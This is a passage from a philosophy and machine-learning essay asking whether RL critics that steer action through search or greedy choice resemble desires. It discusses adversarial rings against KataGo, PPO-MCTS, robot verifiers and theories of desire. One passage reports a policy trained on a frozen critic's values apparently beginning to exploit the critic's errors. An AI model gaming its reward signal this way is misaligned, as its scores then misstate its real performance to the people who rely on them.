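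The amount of search is therefore a poor measure of how far a program optimises reward. Three of the five simulations in the junction example return real payoffs, but ten million simulations in the middle of a long game may return none, in which case the program is maximising its critic's output. MuZero's simulations never return real payoffs, because its own model supplies every reward and value in the search. The argument from unlimited search applies to MuZero only if that model is accurate.

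### Go positions that the network misjudges

Chess and Go have too many positions to search fully. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible chess positions as about $10^{47}$, and Wang and colleagues put the number for Go at about $10^{172}$. How quickly search corrects a critic's errors therefore matters in practice, and an attack on KataGo provides some evidence on this.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not read the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to surround and capture the ring, but it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

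| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance, because so few games were played at the two largest budgets, but the decline from 97 per cent is very unlikely to be. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware.

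For most of a lost game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99 per cent confidence that it would win. The prediction often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Editing such a position to break the ring, while leaving the group inside it surrounded, usually removes the misjudgement, so the error affects a whole class of positions. Until a simulation reaches the capture, nearly every position it scores contains the same ring and is misjudged in the same way, so averaging the scores does not remove the error.

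An earlier attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, after which the adversary also passed and won on the score. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the same method won 15 per cent, although an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 per cent. The losing result was two passes away, so a short search had some chance of finding it, much like the payoff in R, whereas a ring may be in danger for dozens of moves before its capture.

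The experiments do not isolate the critic. KataGo's network produces both move probabilities and values, so a search may also fail because the network gives low probabilities to the moves that would save the ring.

Humans can also exploit the weakness, and another program, Leela Zero, shares it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The same player beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

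### Defences up to 2026

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained network, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and a defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the results for the December 2023 network.

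| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In each row, a program faces an attacker trained against it, so the rows do not show a simple trend over time. Within a single pairing, more search always helped the defender, but how much depended on the attack. Another attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

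KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group of stones is alive by a local rule that fails on large rings. The vision transformer's losses count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents with the same weakness, so no opponent exploits the ring and the program doesn't learn to defend it.

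In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. From openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70.4 per cent of games and the mixed network in 23.9 per cent. The earlier defences failed against newly trained adversaries, but Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network.

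KataGo's training switched to transformers in August 2026. The new networks are stronger and more efficient in ordinary play, but this is weak evidence that they evaluate rings correctly, because the networks that lost to the adversary were also superhuman in ordinary play.

Some programs avoid the problem by searching until they have a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that such solvers solved on a full-size board. The solvers work out which part of the board can affect whether a group survives and search only there. The proof does not depend on a critic's estimate being right, but it covers only whether one group of stones survives and does not choose moves for a whole game.

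### What the attacks settle

The attacks weaken the claim that search corrects the evaluator in practice. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games with more search than almost anyone would use, because real results arrived too late in those games to matter. Those who hold that AlphaZero optimises reward object that agents without search are even easier to exploit, and KataGo did lose every game when it played without search. This shows that search brings play closer to what the rules reward, but not that it brings play all the way there.

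But the attacks give less support to the idea that KataGo pursues something other than winning. KataGo estimated that it would win until a simulation reached the capture of its ring, and then the estimate fell. It misjudged the position, but it did not prefer keeping the ring to winning the game.

The sacrifices Go programs make when ahead are similarly hard to interpret. They count against the hypothesis that the programs pursue captured stones, but they don't show whether the programs pursue reward or wins, because the reward in Go is for winning. The sceptics had named winning as one of the things an evaluator might track in place of reward. Separating the two would take a case where they differ, such as a change in scoring after training. At the junction, a change of that kind redirected the agent only when the search could reach it.

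### Forward search and acting for reasons

Looking ahead may also affect what kind of agent a program is. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in several forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those that search forward with a model of their environment are capable of something "which may reasonably be called action for reasons".

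The junction suggests why a model could make this difference. A Q-learning agent turns right because it stores a larger number for that action, and nothing in the agent represents what turning right leads to. A searching agent has a model in which turning right leads to R and a critic that values R at 7, and it uses both to choose the turn. If someone blocks the door to R and opens a passage to it from L, an agent whose model includes the change can plan the new route at once, while the Q-learning agent would have to learn new action values by trying the routes. The searching agent's choice therefore depends on where its actions lead, which is much of what people mean by doing one thing in order to get another.

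Unlike a greedy agent or Millikan's chicks, a searching agent combines a model with values. An agent can act for a reason even when the reason is bad. When KataGo defends its other stones and neglects a doomed ring, it could be acting for a reason based on a false estimate.

It is less clear that MuZero's search represents the outcomes of its actions, rather than just numbers useful for predicting value, because its hidden states need not correspond to anything on the board. When it runs only one simulation, as in the Atari test, it does not search and acts on its move probabilities alone. Whether the same trained network meets Butlin's condition can therefore depend on how many simulations it runs.

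### Disagreement, control and influence

When a game's result differs from the critic's estimate, training changes the estimate, as in the other agents. Search adds a correction before the agent acts, even when the parameters are frozen. When a simulation reaches the payoff of 4, the average for turning right falls from 7 to 5.5, although the critic's estimate of R stays at 7. This correction lasts only as long as the tree. The next time a frozen agent starts from the junction with a new tree, it values R at 7 again and has to repeat the search to correct the error.

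How much control the critic has at action time depends on the search. With two simulations, the critic's estimates alone decide the turn. If the estimate for R were 10 instead of 7, R would need four visits instead of two before its average fell below L's average of 6. The estimates also determine which positions the search visits, so a room that the critic badly underrates may get too few visits for its real payoff to affect the choice. Estimates for positions that no simulation reaches have no effect on the current move. Engineers can give this control to a critic trained for another purpose by adding a search, as Liu and colleagues did with a language model's PPO critic.

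The critic also influences action selection through training. Its estimates affect the visit counts, which are the training target for the network's move probabilities. If the junction agent trained on searches of three simulations, the target would be a two-thirds chance of turning right. With 15 simulations, it would be a 13 in 15 chance of turning left. The estimates also affect which games the program plays against itself, and so which of its errors it has the chance to correct.

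## Cases where one critic changes role

Adding search to a trained agent can give its critic control over action selection that it lacked during training. Such cases test the claim that how much an estimate resembles a desire depends on how the agent uses it, not on what it predicts. If the claim is right, engineers should be able to change a critic's role without changing its parameters.

### A PPO critic that guides text generation

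Developers normally discard PPO's critic after training a language model, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it in a tree search called PPO-MCTS. The search runs 10 to 50 simulations before each token, depending on the task. It works much like AlphaZero's search, with the PPO policy supplying the probabilities and the critic scoring partial texts.

Liu's team compared this with ordinary sampling from the same policy on four tasks: changing the sentiment of a text, avoiding toxic language, writing background knowledge that helps another model answer common-sense questions, and giving users helpful and harmless replies.

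| Task | Measure | Policy alone | With critic and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative prompt positively | Success rate | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive prompt negatively | Success rate | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Avoid toxic text | Average worst toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Write background knowledge | Accuracy of the other model's answers | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Reply to users | Average score from a reward model | 1.72 | 1.75 |

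Human judges also found that the search produced the requested sentiment more often. But they more often judged the policy's own text more relevant to the prompt, by 44 to 37 per cent for positive continuations and 50 to 30 per cent for negative ones.

The critic does not account for the whole gain. With one simulation and one candidate token, the program always takes the policy's most probable token, so the critic cannot affect the choice. That setting already produced 64.1 per cent positive continuations. Training for nine times more PPO steps had a similar effect without using the critic to select tokens. The policy alone then reached 86.3 per cent, although its text was less fluent.

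Simpler ways of using the same critic worked much less well on the positive-sentiment task:

| Use of the critic during generation | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Choosing among 50 finished continuations | 51.5% |
| Scoring candidates for the next token, without search | 62.5% |
| Scoring partial texts in a search | 86.7% |

The critic has control in every row except the first, but using it to score finished continuations brought no improvement, possibly because PPO does not train its critic to score complete texts. Using it to score tokens without search made the text less fluent and cut the average score on the task of replying to users from 1.72 to 0.89.

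Letting a critic choose actions can reduce the reward an agent earns, as at the junction. Suppose PPO used the inaccurate critic only as a baseline and trained an actor that turns left 90 per cent of the time, which earns 5.8 on average. If engineers then let the critic choose the room, the agent turns right every time and earns 4, because the critic's error, which had no effect on the expected update, now determines the turn. More search would correct the error only if the simulations had access to the real reward. In three of the four language tasks they did not, because Liu and colleagues assumed that the reward would be unavailable during generation and used the critic's estimate even for finished texts.

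The critic's parameters are the same before and after this change, and it still predicts the return the PPO policy would earn from a partial text. Only the surrounding program is different, which supports the view that the critic's role is a property of the system. The content of the predictions still matters, because random numbers in their place would also have controlled the text but would not have steered it towards positive sentiment.

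### Value models trained for guidance

Some later systems train a value model from the start to guide generation. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains one with 1.5 billion parameters on the reasoning of a small language model, then uses it to steer models of up to 14 billion parameters. This critic did not influence the larger models' training. The paper warns that the critic's scores may become less reliable as newer models produce text unlike its training data.

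A reward model could fill the same role, but *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues against this because reward models are trained on complete responses and so score partial ones less accurately. Liu's results are consistent with this argument, since the share of positive continuations fell from 86.7 to 81 per cent when a reward model replaced the critic in the search.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) handles errors in the value model by letting the generator backtrack. A program can delete a few bad words and try again, but a robot cannot always undo a movement. At the junction, an agent that can backtrack could leave R if something inside the room lowered the mistaken estimate of 7.

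*Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) uses a value model in a recommendation system to select which partial recommendations to extend when generating training candidates. With equal computing budgets, this worked better than beam search, which keeps the continuations that are most probable under the policy. By guiding generation, the value model also influences what the policy learns from.

*Unlocking the Critic* freezes the critic from a PPO run on mathematics, calibrates its values, and continues to train the policy with those values as the only reward. When the values were converted to pass or fail, the policy matched one trained on checked answers, with responses capped at 5,120 tokens. With continuous values, performance rose above that level and then fell back, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the critic's errors.

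The frozen critic does not control the policy's next token, but its estimate no longer falls when an answer is wrong. Training instead changes the policy to raise the estimate. An agent trained this way would learn to turn right at the junction, and the real reward of 4 could not correct it because training no longer uses that reward. A new use can therefore make an estimate more like a desire in one respect without giving it control over the next action.

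### A critic that chooses among a robot's proposals

The same kind of change is possible in robots. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They froze it, let it attempt each task, and recorded which attempts succeeded. They then trained a small critic to predict success from the current images, the recent history and the next eight actions. At run time, the frozen model proposes two action sequences, the critic scores both, and the robot carries out the first eight actions of the higher-scoring one. The process then repeats.

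| Task | Model alone | Critic chooses between two |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks, average | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Real robot: put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Real robot: take a cube from a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Real robot: put a strawberry in a closet and close it | 32% | 56% |
| Real robot, average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

With 50 attempts per task and method, the drawer result could be chance, but the combined improvement on the real robot is very unlikely to be. Choosing at random between the two proposals gave 77.5 per cent in simulation, so sampling twice did not help by itself. This is expected, because a random choice between two samples has the same distribution as a single sample.

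The critic estimates the chance of success if the robot carries out the proposed actions and then continues with the frozen model alone. The robot no longer follows that policy, because the critic chooses again after every eight actions. If its choices help, its estimates will tend to be too low, just as an estimate of 5 for the junction becomes too low when the agent learns to turn left more often. The robot can still choose well, because the choice depends only on which score is higher.

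Such a critic's control over the action depends on what the actor proposes. Suppose the actor proposes left 90 per cent of the time, and the critic, which wrongly rates right above left, chooses among several independent proposals. The agent then turns right whenever at least one proposal is "right".

| Number of proposals | Probability of turning right | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.80 |
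| 2 | 19% | 5.62 |
| 10 | 65% | 4.70 |
| 32 | 97% | 4.07 |

An actor that never proposed turning right would make the error harmless.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern on a simulated task of moving two cubes. Success rose from 5 per cent with one proposal to 77 per cent with four, then fell to 62 per cent with 32 proposals. The paper attributes such declines to unusual actions that the critic overrates, which appear more often in larger samples.

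The paper also compares two roles for critics trained by the same method, using only recorded data. Across 30 tasks, agents succeeded 47.9 per cent of the time when the critic helped to train the actor, and 68.5 per cent when the actor learned by imitation and the critic chose among its proposals. Much of this difference may come from choosing among proposals at run time. On a puzzle task, an actor trained with the critic's help succeeded 32 per cent of the time alone and up to 72 per cent when the critic also chose among its proposals. The best result with an imitation-trained actor was 78 per cent.

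*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another robot whose critic chooses among proposed actions, here from a policy that reinforcement learning has already improved. The researchers sample more randomly to give the critic more varied options.

Engineers can also use a critic's slope at run time. One method tested in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an action from a frozen policy and moves it several steps up the critic's slope before the agent acts. In the steering example, five steps of 0.1 would move the action from the midpoint to fully right, as five DDPG updates did. But DDPG stores the change in the actor's parameters, whereas this method changes only the current action. The slope therefore has control in this method and influence in DDPG. If engineers corrected the critic to $4 + 2a$, the agent would steer left on its next run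 without any training.

### Chess moves from three kinds of prediction

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without searching. They used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning in each position from 10 million human games and after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion move values. The networks learned to predict Stockfish's estimates instead of learning from rewards, but their own value estimates play the same role in choosing a move as a critic's.

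One kind of network predicted action values, and the program played the move with the highest value. Another predicted the value of a position for the player whose turn it was. The program tried each legal move and played the one leading to the position with the lowest value, because the opponent would move next. A third kind predicted which move Stockfish would choose, and the program played the most probable one.

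The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues compared the three kinds of prediction in a tournament between smaller networks. The ratings below are relative to the network that predicted expert moves.

| Prediction | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of examples |
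|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Expert moves | 0 | 0 |

Action values did better than state values because they provided more data. Each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value. Expert moves did worse even with equal data, perhaps because recording only the best move discards Stockfish's evaluations of the others.

AlphaZero's network outputs both move probabilities and a position value, so the two can be compared within one network. Without search, AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played the most probable move and 1992 when it chose by the value of the resulting positions. Choosing by value takes more computation because the program has to evaluate the position after every legal move. With a search of 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero was rated 2470.

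Ruoss and colleagues also had to override some of the estimates. Their networks do not take earlier positions as input, so they cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When a move would do this, the program resets its value to 50 per cent before choosing. This shows directly that the estimates control action selection, since changing one can change the move while the network stays the same.

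A second problem arose in won positions. Several moves could all have a predicted winning chance near 100 per cent, and the program sometimes kept choosing among them without finishing the game, because an undiscounted chance of winning is no higher for a quick win than for a slow one. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

The program that uses the state-value network favors low values, which supports the claim about use. As with the Q-learning agent, the choice rule determines whether the program favors or avoids high values.

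The network that predicts expert moves is harder to reconcile with the claim. Changing its output also changes the move, so it has as much control as the value networks, but it doesn't estimate how good any outcome is. If control were enough, a network that copied an expert's habits would be just as desire-like as one that ranked moves by their chance of winning. The two differ in what they can do when the best move is unavailable. The action-value network's ranking of all legal moves had a rank correlation of 0.26 with Stockfish's, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.12 for the expert-move network. What a network represents affects how well an agent can pursue the same outcome by another route, and that ability is part of Ward's standard for a directive representation.

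### One network read as a policy or as a critic

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) shows that one set of numbers can serve as both policy and critic, whereas the critic in the cases so far is a separate component or output. The paper's agents maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\bar\pi$. The penalty is a temperature $\tau$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the agent's policy differs from $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ chooses all actions with equal probability, subtracting the penalty is the same as adding SAC's entropy bonus at each step, apart from a constant.

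For given action values, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

Soft Q-learning learns $Q$ and computes the policy from it. Rearranging the first formula gives the action values in terms of the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

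Suppose the temperature is 1, the reference policy turns each way half the time, and the agent turns right with a probability of 0.731. The state value and the reference probabilities cancel in the difference between the two action values:

$$Q(\text{right}) - Q(\text{left}) = \log \frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1.$$

The policy fixes this difference but leaves the level open:

| State value | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of right |
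|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.731 |
| 6.62 | 6 | 7 | 0.731 |
| 106.62 | 106 | 107 | 0.731 |

The second row shows the misjudged critic. Someone who knew only the policy at J could not tell which row was correct, but the level of the values would matter to an agent deciding whether to go to J. Inferring even the difference between the values requires knowing the temperature and the reference policy. At a temperature of 2, the same probabilities would imply a difference of 2.

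The equivalence also covers learning. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error between an action value and the observed return. Schulman and colleagues prove that, if the actions come from the current policy, the average gradient is the sum of a policy gradient, scaled by the temperature, and a gradient that fits the state value. At the junction, with the misjudged critic, a temperature of 1 and true returns of 6 and 4, the average changes before multiplying by the learning rate are:

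| Part of the update | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.59 | −0.59 |
| Fitting the state value | −0.59 | −1.60 |
| Total, equal to the soft Q-learning update | 0 | −2.19 |

If we interpret the update as Q-learning, it leaves the correct estimate for left unchanged and lowers the estimate for right. The same update makes left more likely and lowers the value of J if we interpret it as an actor-critic update.

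The gradients match on average, though individual samples can differ. The match does not extend to Q-learning on old data from a replay buffer. It also requires weighting the state-value part by $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At the usual Atari temperature of 0.01, this weight is 100 instead of A2C's usual 0.5, and both methods became unstable. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the two parts to A2C's usual settings, the learning curves were almost identical in most games.

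*A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) explains that ordinary Q-learning is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit the policy always takes the highest-valued action, so its probabilities no longer show how much higher that action's estimate is than the others.

A policy's implied values can be inaccurate. With a temperature of 1 and an even reference policy, an actor that turns left 88 per cent of the time implies the correct difference of 2 between the rooms. If training without the penalty raised that probability to 99 per cent, the implied difference would be 4.6, even with the same rewards.

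An actor's internal states may also contain information about value that its probabilities do not reveal. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates values by fitting a small readout to these states. On two language models, using the estimates as a baseline gave better overall results than PPO with a separate critic, although PPO did better in some subjects. An agent may therefore still contain information about value after its separate critic is removed, but the readout's success does not show that the actor uses this information to choose its words.

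In Schulman's network, whether the critic controls the action depends on which numbers count as the critic. The difference between the action values at J controls the turn there, but the state value does not. This is true whether the network is called a policy or a critic, which favours looking at use rather than labels. But the equivalence also makes use and content harder to separate. At a fixed temperature and reference policy, the estimate that right is better by 1 and the tendency to turn right 73 per cent of the time are the same fact about the network, so engineers cannot change one without changing the other.

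## Whether control over action makes a critic desire-like

The differences between these roles suggest an argument about which critics resemble desires:

1. A desire is a state that disposes its owner to bring about what it favours.
2. A critic's estimates give an agent such a disposition only if the critic has control at action time.
3. Critics that make greedy choices or guide a search have this control. Critics that only help to train an actor do not.
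4. So greedy and search critics are like desires in this respect, and baseline critics are not.

Premise 3 follows from how the agents work. Lowering a greedy agent's estimate for turning right from 7 to 5.5 makes it turn left, while changing a baseline critic's estimates does not affect the actor's next turn. The disagreements are about what desires are and whether training an actor might count as moving the agent.

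Premise 1 is a version of the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In the theory's simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This would mean that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so many defenders, including Michael Smith, instead hold that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where they think the mangoes are.

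A greedy critic satisfies only the simple version, because it favours a turn regardless of where it leads. A search critic also satisfies the refined version, if the agent's model counts as a set of beliefs about means.

### Acting without wanting, and wanting without acting

Some dispositions to act do not seem to be desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault, and serves that way because of the belief. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) discusses Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. *Can machines have desires?* (Tan) describes a man who often leaves the refrigerator door open when he is hungry, purely out of habit, and is annoyed when the food spoils.

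If a disposition to act is not enough for a desire, then control over action is not enough either. The chess network that predicts expert moves controls action without rating any outcome, much like Radioman. A greedy critic differs from both because the agent chooses its action by comparing the critic's value estimates. The argument is therefore more plausible for components that both estimate value and control action, but even then it shows only that they are *like* desires in one respect.

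Other cases suggest that a desire need not involve action. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but feel hope when the sun shines and despair when clouds gather. If they want sunshine, a critic without control over action might have desires too. Defenders of premise 1 can reply that the Weather Watchers only have wishes. Tan doubts that wishes and desires differ in kind, since a wish can become a desire when someone merely learns that they can do something about it.

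Even if Tan is right, the example gives us little reason to think that baseline critics are desire-like. We think that the Weather Watchers want sunshine because of what they feel, and a Weather Watcher without feelings would only register the weather. A baseline critic registers how well the agent is likely to do, but its role gives us no reason to think that it cares.

Some philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holistic accounts, on which a state is a desire if it has enough of the features that desires typically have. The usual list includes disposing its owner to act, to feel pleasure, to judge something good, and to attend to reasons for it. Control over action would then count towards a state being a desire, but would not by itself decide whether it is one.

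A search critic may also have some of a desire's effect on attention. T. M. Scanlon describes a desire as a state in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations in favour of something. AlphaZero's search likewise returns more often to moves that lead to highly rated positions. Unlike a desire in Scanlon's sense, however, the search also finds reasons against, such as the reward of only 4 in R.

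### Carruthers on values that can be correct

Philosophers who accept premise 1 usually also hold that desires have world-to-mind fit, but Carruthers denies this. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone imagines carrying out a plan, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents that outcome. The pleasure carries information about adaptive value, so the desire can be correct or incorrect. To decide, the person uses these responses to work out expected value and then forms an intention, which is the only one of these states with world-to-mind fit.

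A greedy agent has a similar structure. Its estimates of 7 and 6 represent value, the 7 is wrong, and the action its choice rule selects takes the place of an intention. A searching agent is closer still, because it evaluates outcomes it has simulated but not reached. This account doesn't require consciousness either, since Carruthers counts the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure.

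The objection to the control argument is that the critic's estimate remains a prediction even when it controls the action, and that only the selected action has a desire's direction of fit. But Carruthers concludes that desires have correctness conditions, not that such value representations fail to be desires. His account therefore gives a different reason for calling a greedy critic desire-like, namely that it supplies the values that a decision compares.

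A baseline critic also represents value, but the agent doesn't use its estimates to choose actions. Carruthers says that pleasure gets its correctness conditions from its roles in both decision-making and evaluative learning, so the baseline critic plays only the learning role. He adds that desires include an automatic urge to act, which leads to action unless something inhibits it, and that this urge *does* have world-to-mind fit. A simple greedy agent has no separate urge to inhibit, because the same number represents the value of turning right and, if it is the highest, makes the agent turn right.

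*On Valence* (Carruthers 2023) defends this view of pleasure against Barlassina and Hayward's imperativism, which holds that pleasure and displeasure are commands about an experience, roughly "more of this!" and "less of this!". If imperativism is right, a critic's estimate matches pleasure poorly. The advantage matches it better, because a positive advantage makes the action just taken more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With a baseline of 6.5 at the junction, returns of 6 and 4 would both give negative advantages, which correspond to "less of this!". These commands affect later behaviour through training, so under imperativism a baseline critic would help produce something like pleasure but would not control the current action.

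Another group of theories holds that to want something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good to you. Rating states is not enough to make a baseline critic desire-like on these theories, because a high rating means "good" only if it is used that way in the rest of the program. Raising a baseline critic's estimate for a state makes every return from that state count for less.

### Values needed for learning

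In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, a paper on human and animal behaviour, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) question the contrast between agents that use values and agents that do not. Some researchers doubt that the brain represents the values of actions, and have proposed policy gradient methods as a simpler model without them. Fox and Loewenstein reply that these methods still need values for learning, though not for acting.

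Even the return that REINFORCE uses is an estimate of an action's value, based on one sample. Using the immediate reward instead would not work in general. If the agent at the junction collects its reward one step after entering a room, both turns have an immediate reward of zero, so weighting them by immediate reward would never teach it to prefer left. It has to use the later reward of 6 or 4. Immediate reward is enough only in tasks where a choice doesn't affect later rewards. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such tasks in behavioural experiments has made policy gradients appear not to use values.

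Fox and Loewenstein describe policy gradient and Q-learning agents as both having an actor and a critic in a broad sense. A policy gradient agent stores its actor, but its critic is "volatile", meaning that the agent estimates values for an update and does not keep them. A Q-learning agent stores its critic and derives a volatile actor from it. They also argue that the agent is the whole algorithm, not just a network. If so, evaluation is part of both agents, and premise 3 may reflect only whether each one stores its values.

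Most of this is compatible with the control argument. Fox and Loewenstein agree that a policy gradient agent does not use stored values when it acts. They show that values have influence through training, but premise 2 is about control.

Their point also applies less to the learned baseline critic than to the return. REINFORCE learns from returns alone, so the return supplies the value that learning needs, and the learned critic is optional. DDPG supports their point better because its actor learns only from the critic. But once engineers freeze the actor and deploy it without the critic, it does no evaluation.

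Fox and Loewenstein add that value in the standard sense exists only under certain assumptions, such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk, and that researchers have challenged all of these for animals and people. Anyone who wants to model human desires on a critic therefore has to say what the critic would estimate when these assumptions fail.

### Whether a teacher's evaluations are the pupil's

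Some writers on human motivation argue that the critic still controls action even when the actor acts alone, because the actor does what the critic trained it to do. If they are right, Premise 2 is false, because a critic's past effects on the actor could dispose the agent to act.

Their opponents give the example of heroin. A person's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, yet someone who has never taken it may not want to. On this view, the preference is in the actor, which learned from a lifetime of other experiences, and we would get the person's values wrong if we looked only at the critic's response. Defenders of the critic answer that when the person thinks about heroin, the critic also evaluates withdrawal and a ruined life, and those estimates outweigh its estimate of the high. Both sides can explain why the person avoids the drug, so the example doesn't decide between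 them.

At the junction, an actor that learned through one-step updates to turn right keeps turning right after engineers correct the critic. It does so because of the critic's earlier estimate, and the corrected estimate has no effect on its behaviour.

A teacher's influence on a pupil works in a similar way. Suppose a driving instructor cares about warning other road users and trains a pupil to signal before every turn. Years later, the pupil still signals on empty roads. The instructor's evaluation explains the habit, but the pupil may think signalling there is pointless, and the instructor could change their mind without affecting the pupil's driving. The pupil may also have come to care about warning people. If the indicator broke, a pupil who cared would look for another way to warn them, such as a hand signal, while a pupil with only the habit would push the lever and drive on.

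The comparison with a teacher and a pupil still applies when a critic and an actor belong to the same agent, because a desire that someone no longer has can explain what they do now. For example, someone may start taking the stairs to lose weight and still take them out of habit long after they have stopped caring about their weight.

How much influence a critic has during training also depends on the algorithm. A baseline critic predicts returns, but the actor still learns from the returns it actually receives. In DDPG, the actor learns only from the critic's estimates. DDPG updates its actor at every time step, so changing the slope of those estimates can affect the very next action, though only slightly. The critic still influences actions through the actor rather than controlling them directly, but during training this influence can take effect almost immediately. Once training stops,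 changing the critic no longer affects the agent's actions.

### Does the reward theory favour a critic that never acts?

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly base their account of desire on learning instead of action. On their reward theory, wanting something for its own sake means treating it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back in time with his partner and sees her smile. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, he wants the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised, so he has it even when he isn't dancing.

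The theory's main support is that one brain system, which releases dopamine, seems to contribute to all the usual effects of desire. Tan points out that severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells in this system, can take away voluntary movement. Reward can also occur without pleasure. In one study Tan describes, people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for morphine doses so low that they rated them worthless.

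Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in the right way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the theory conflates two senses of "reward". In psychology a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, but in everyday speech it is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for. The review also objects that, for Schroeder, a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means to keeping the body in balance.

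Arpaly and Schroeder's learning-based theory of desire picks out the reward function, which determines what counts as a reward, as the desire-like part of an agent. It excludes every critic, whether the critic only helps to train an actor or is used to choose actions greedily. A critic predicts reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder explicitly refuse to identify desires with predictions of reward because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Engineers often deploy an agent without its reward function, which would leave the agent with no desires of this kind.

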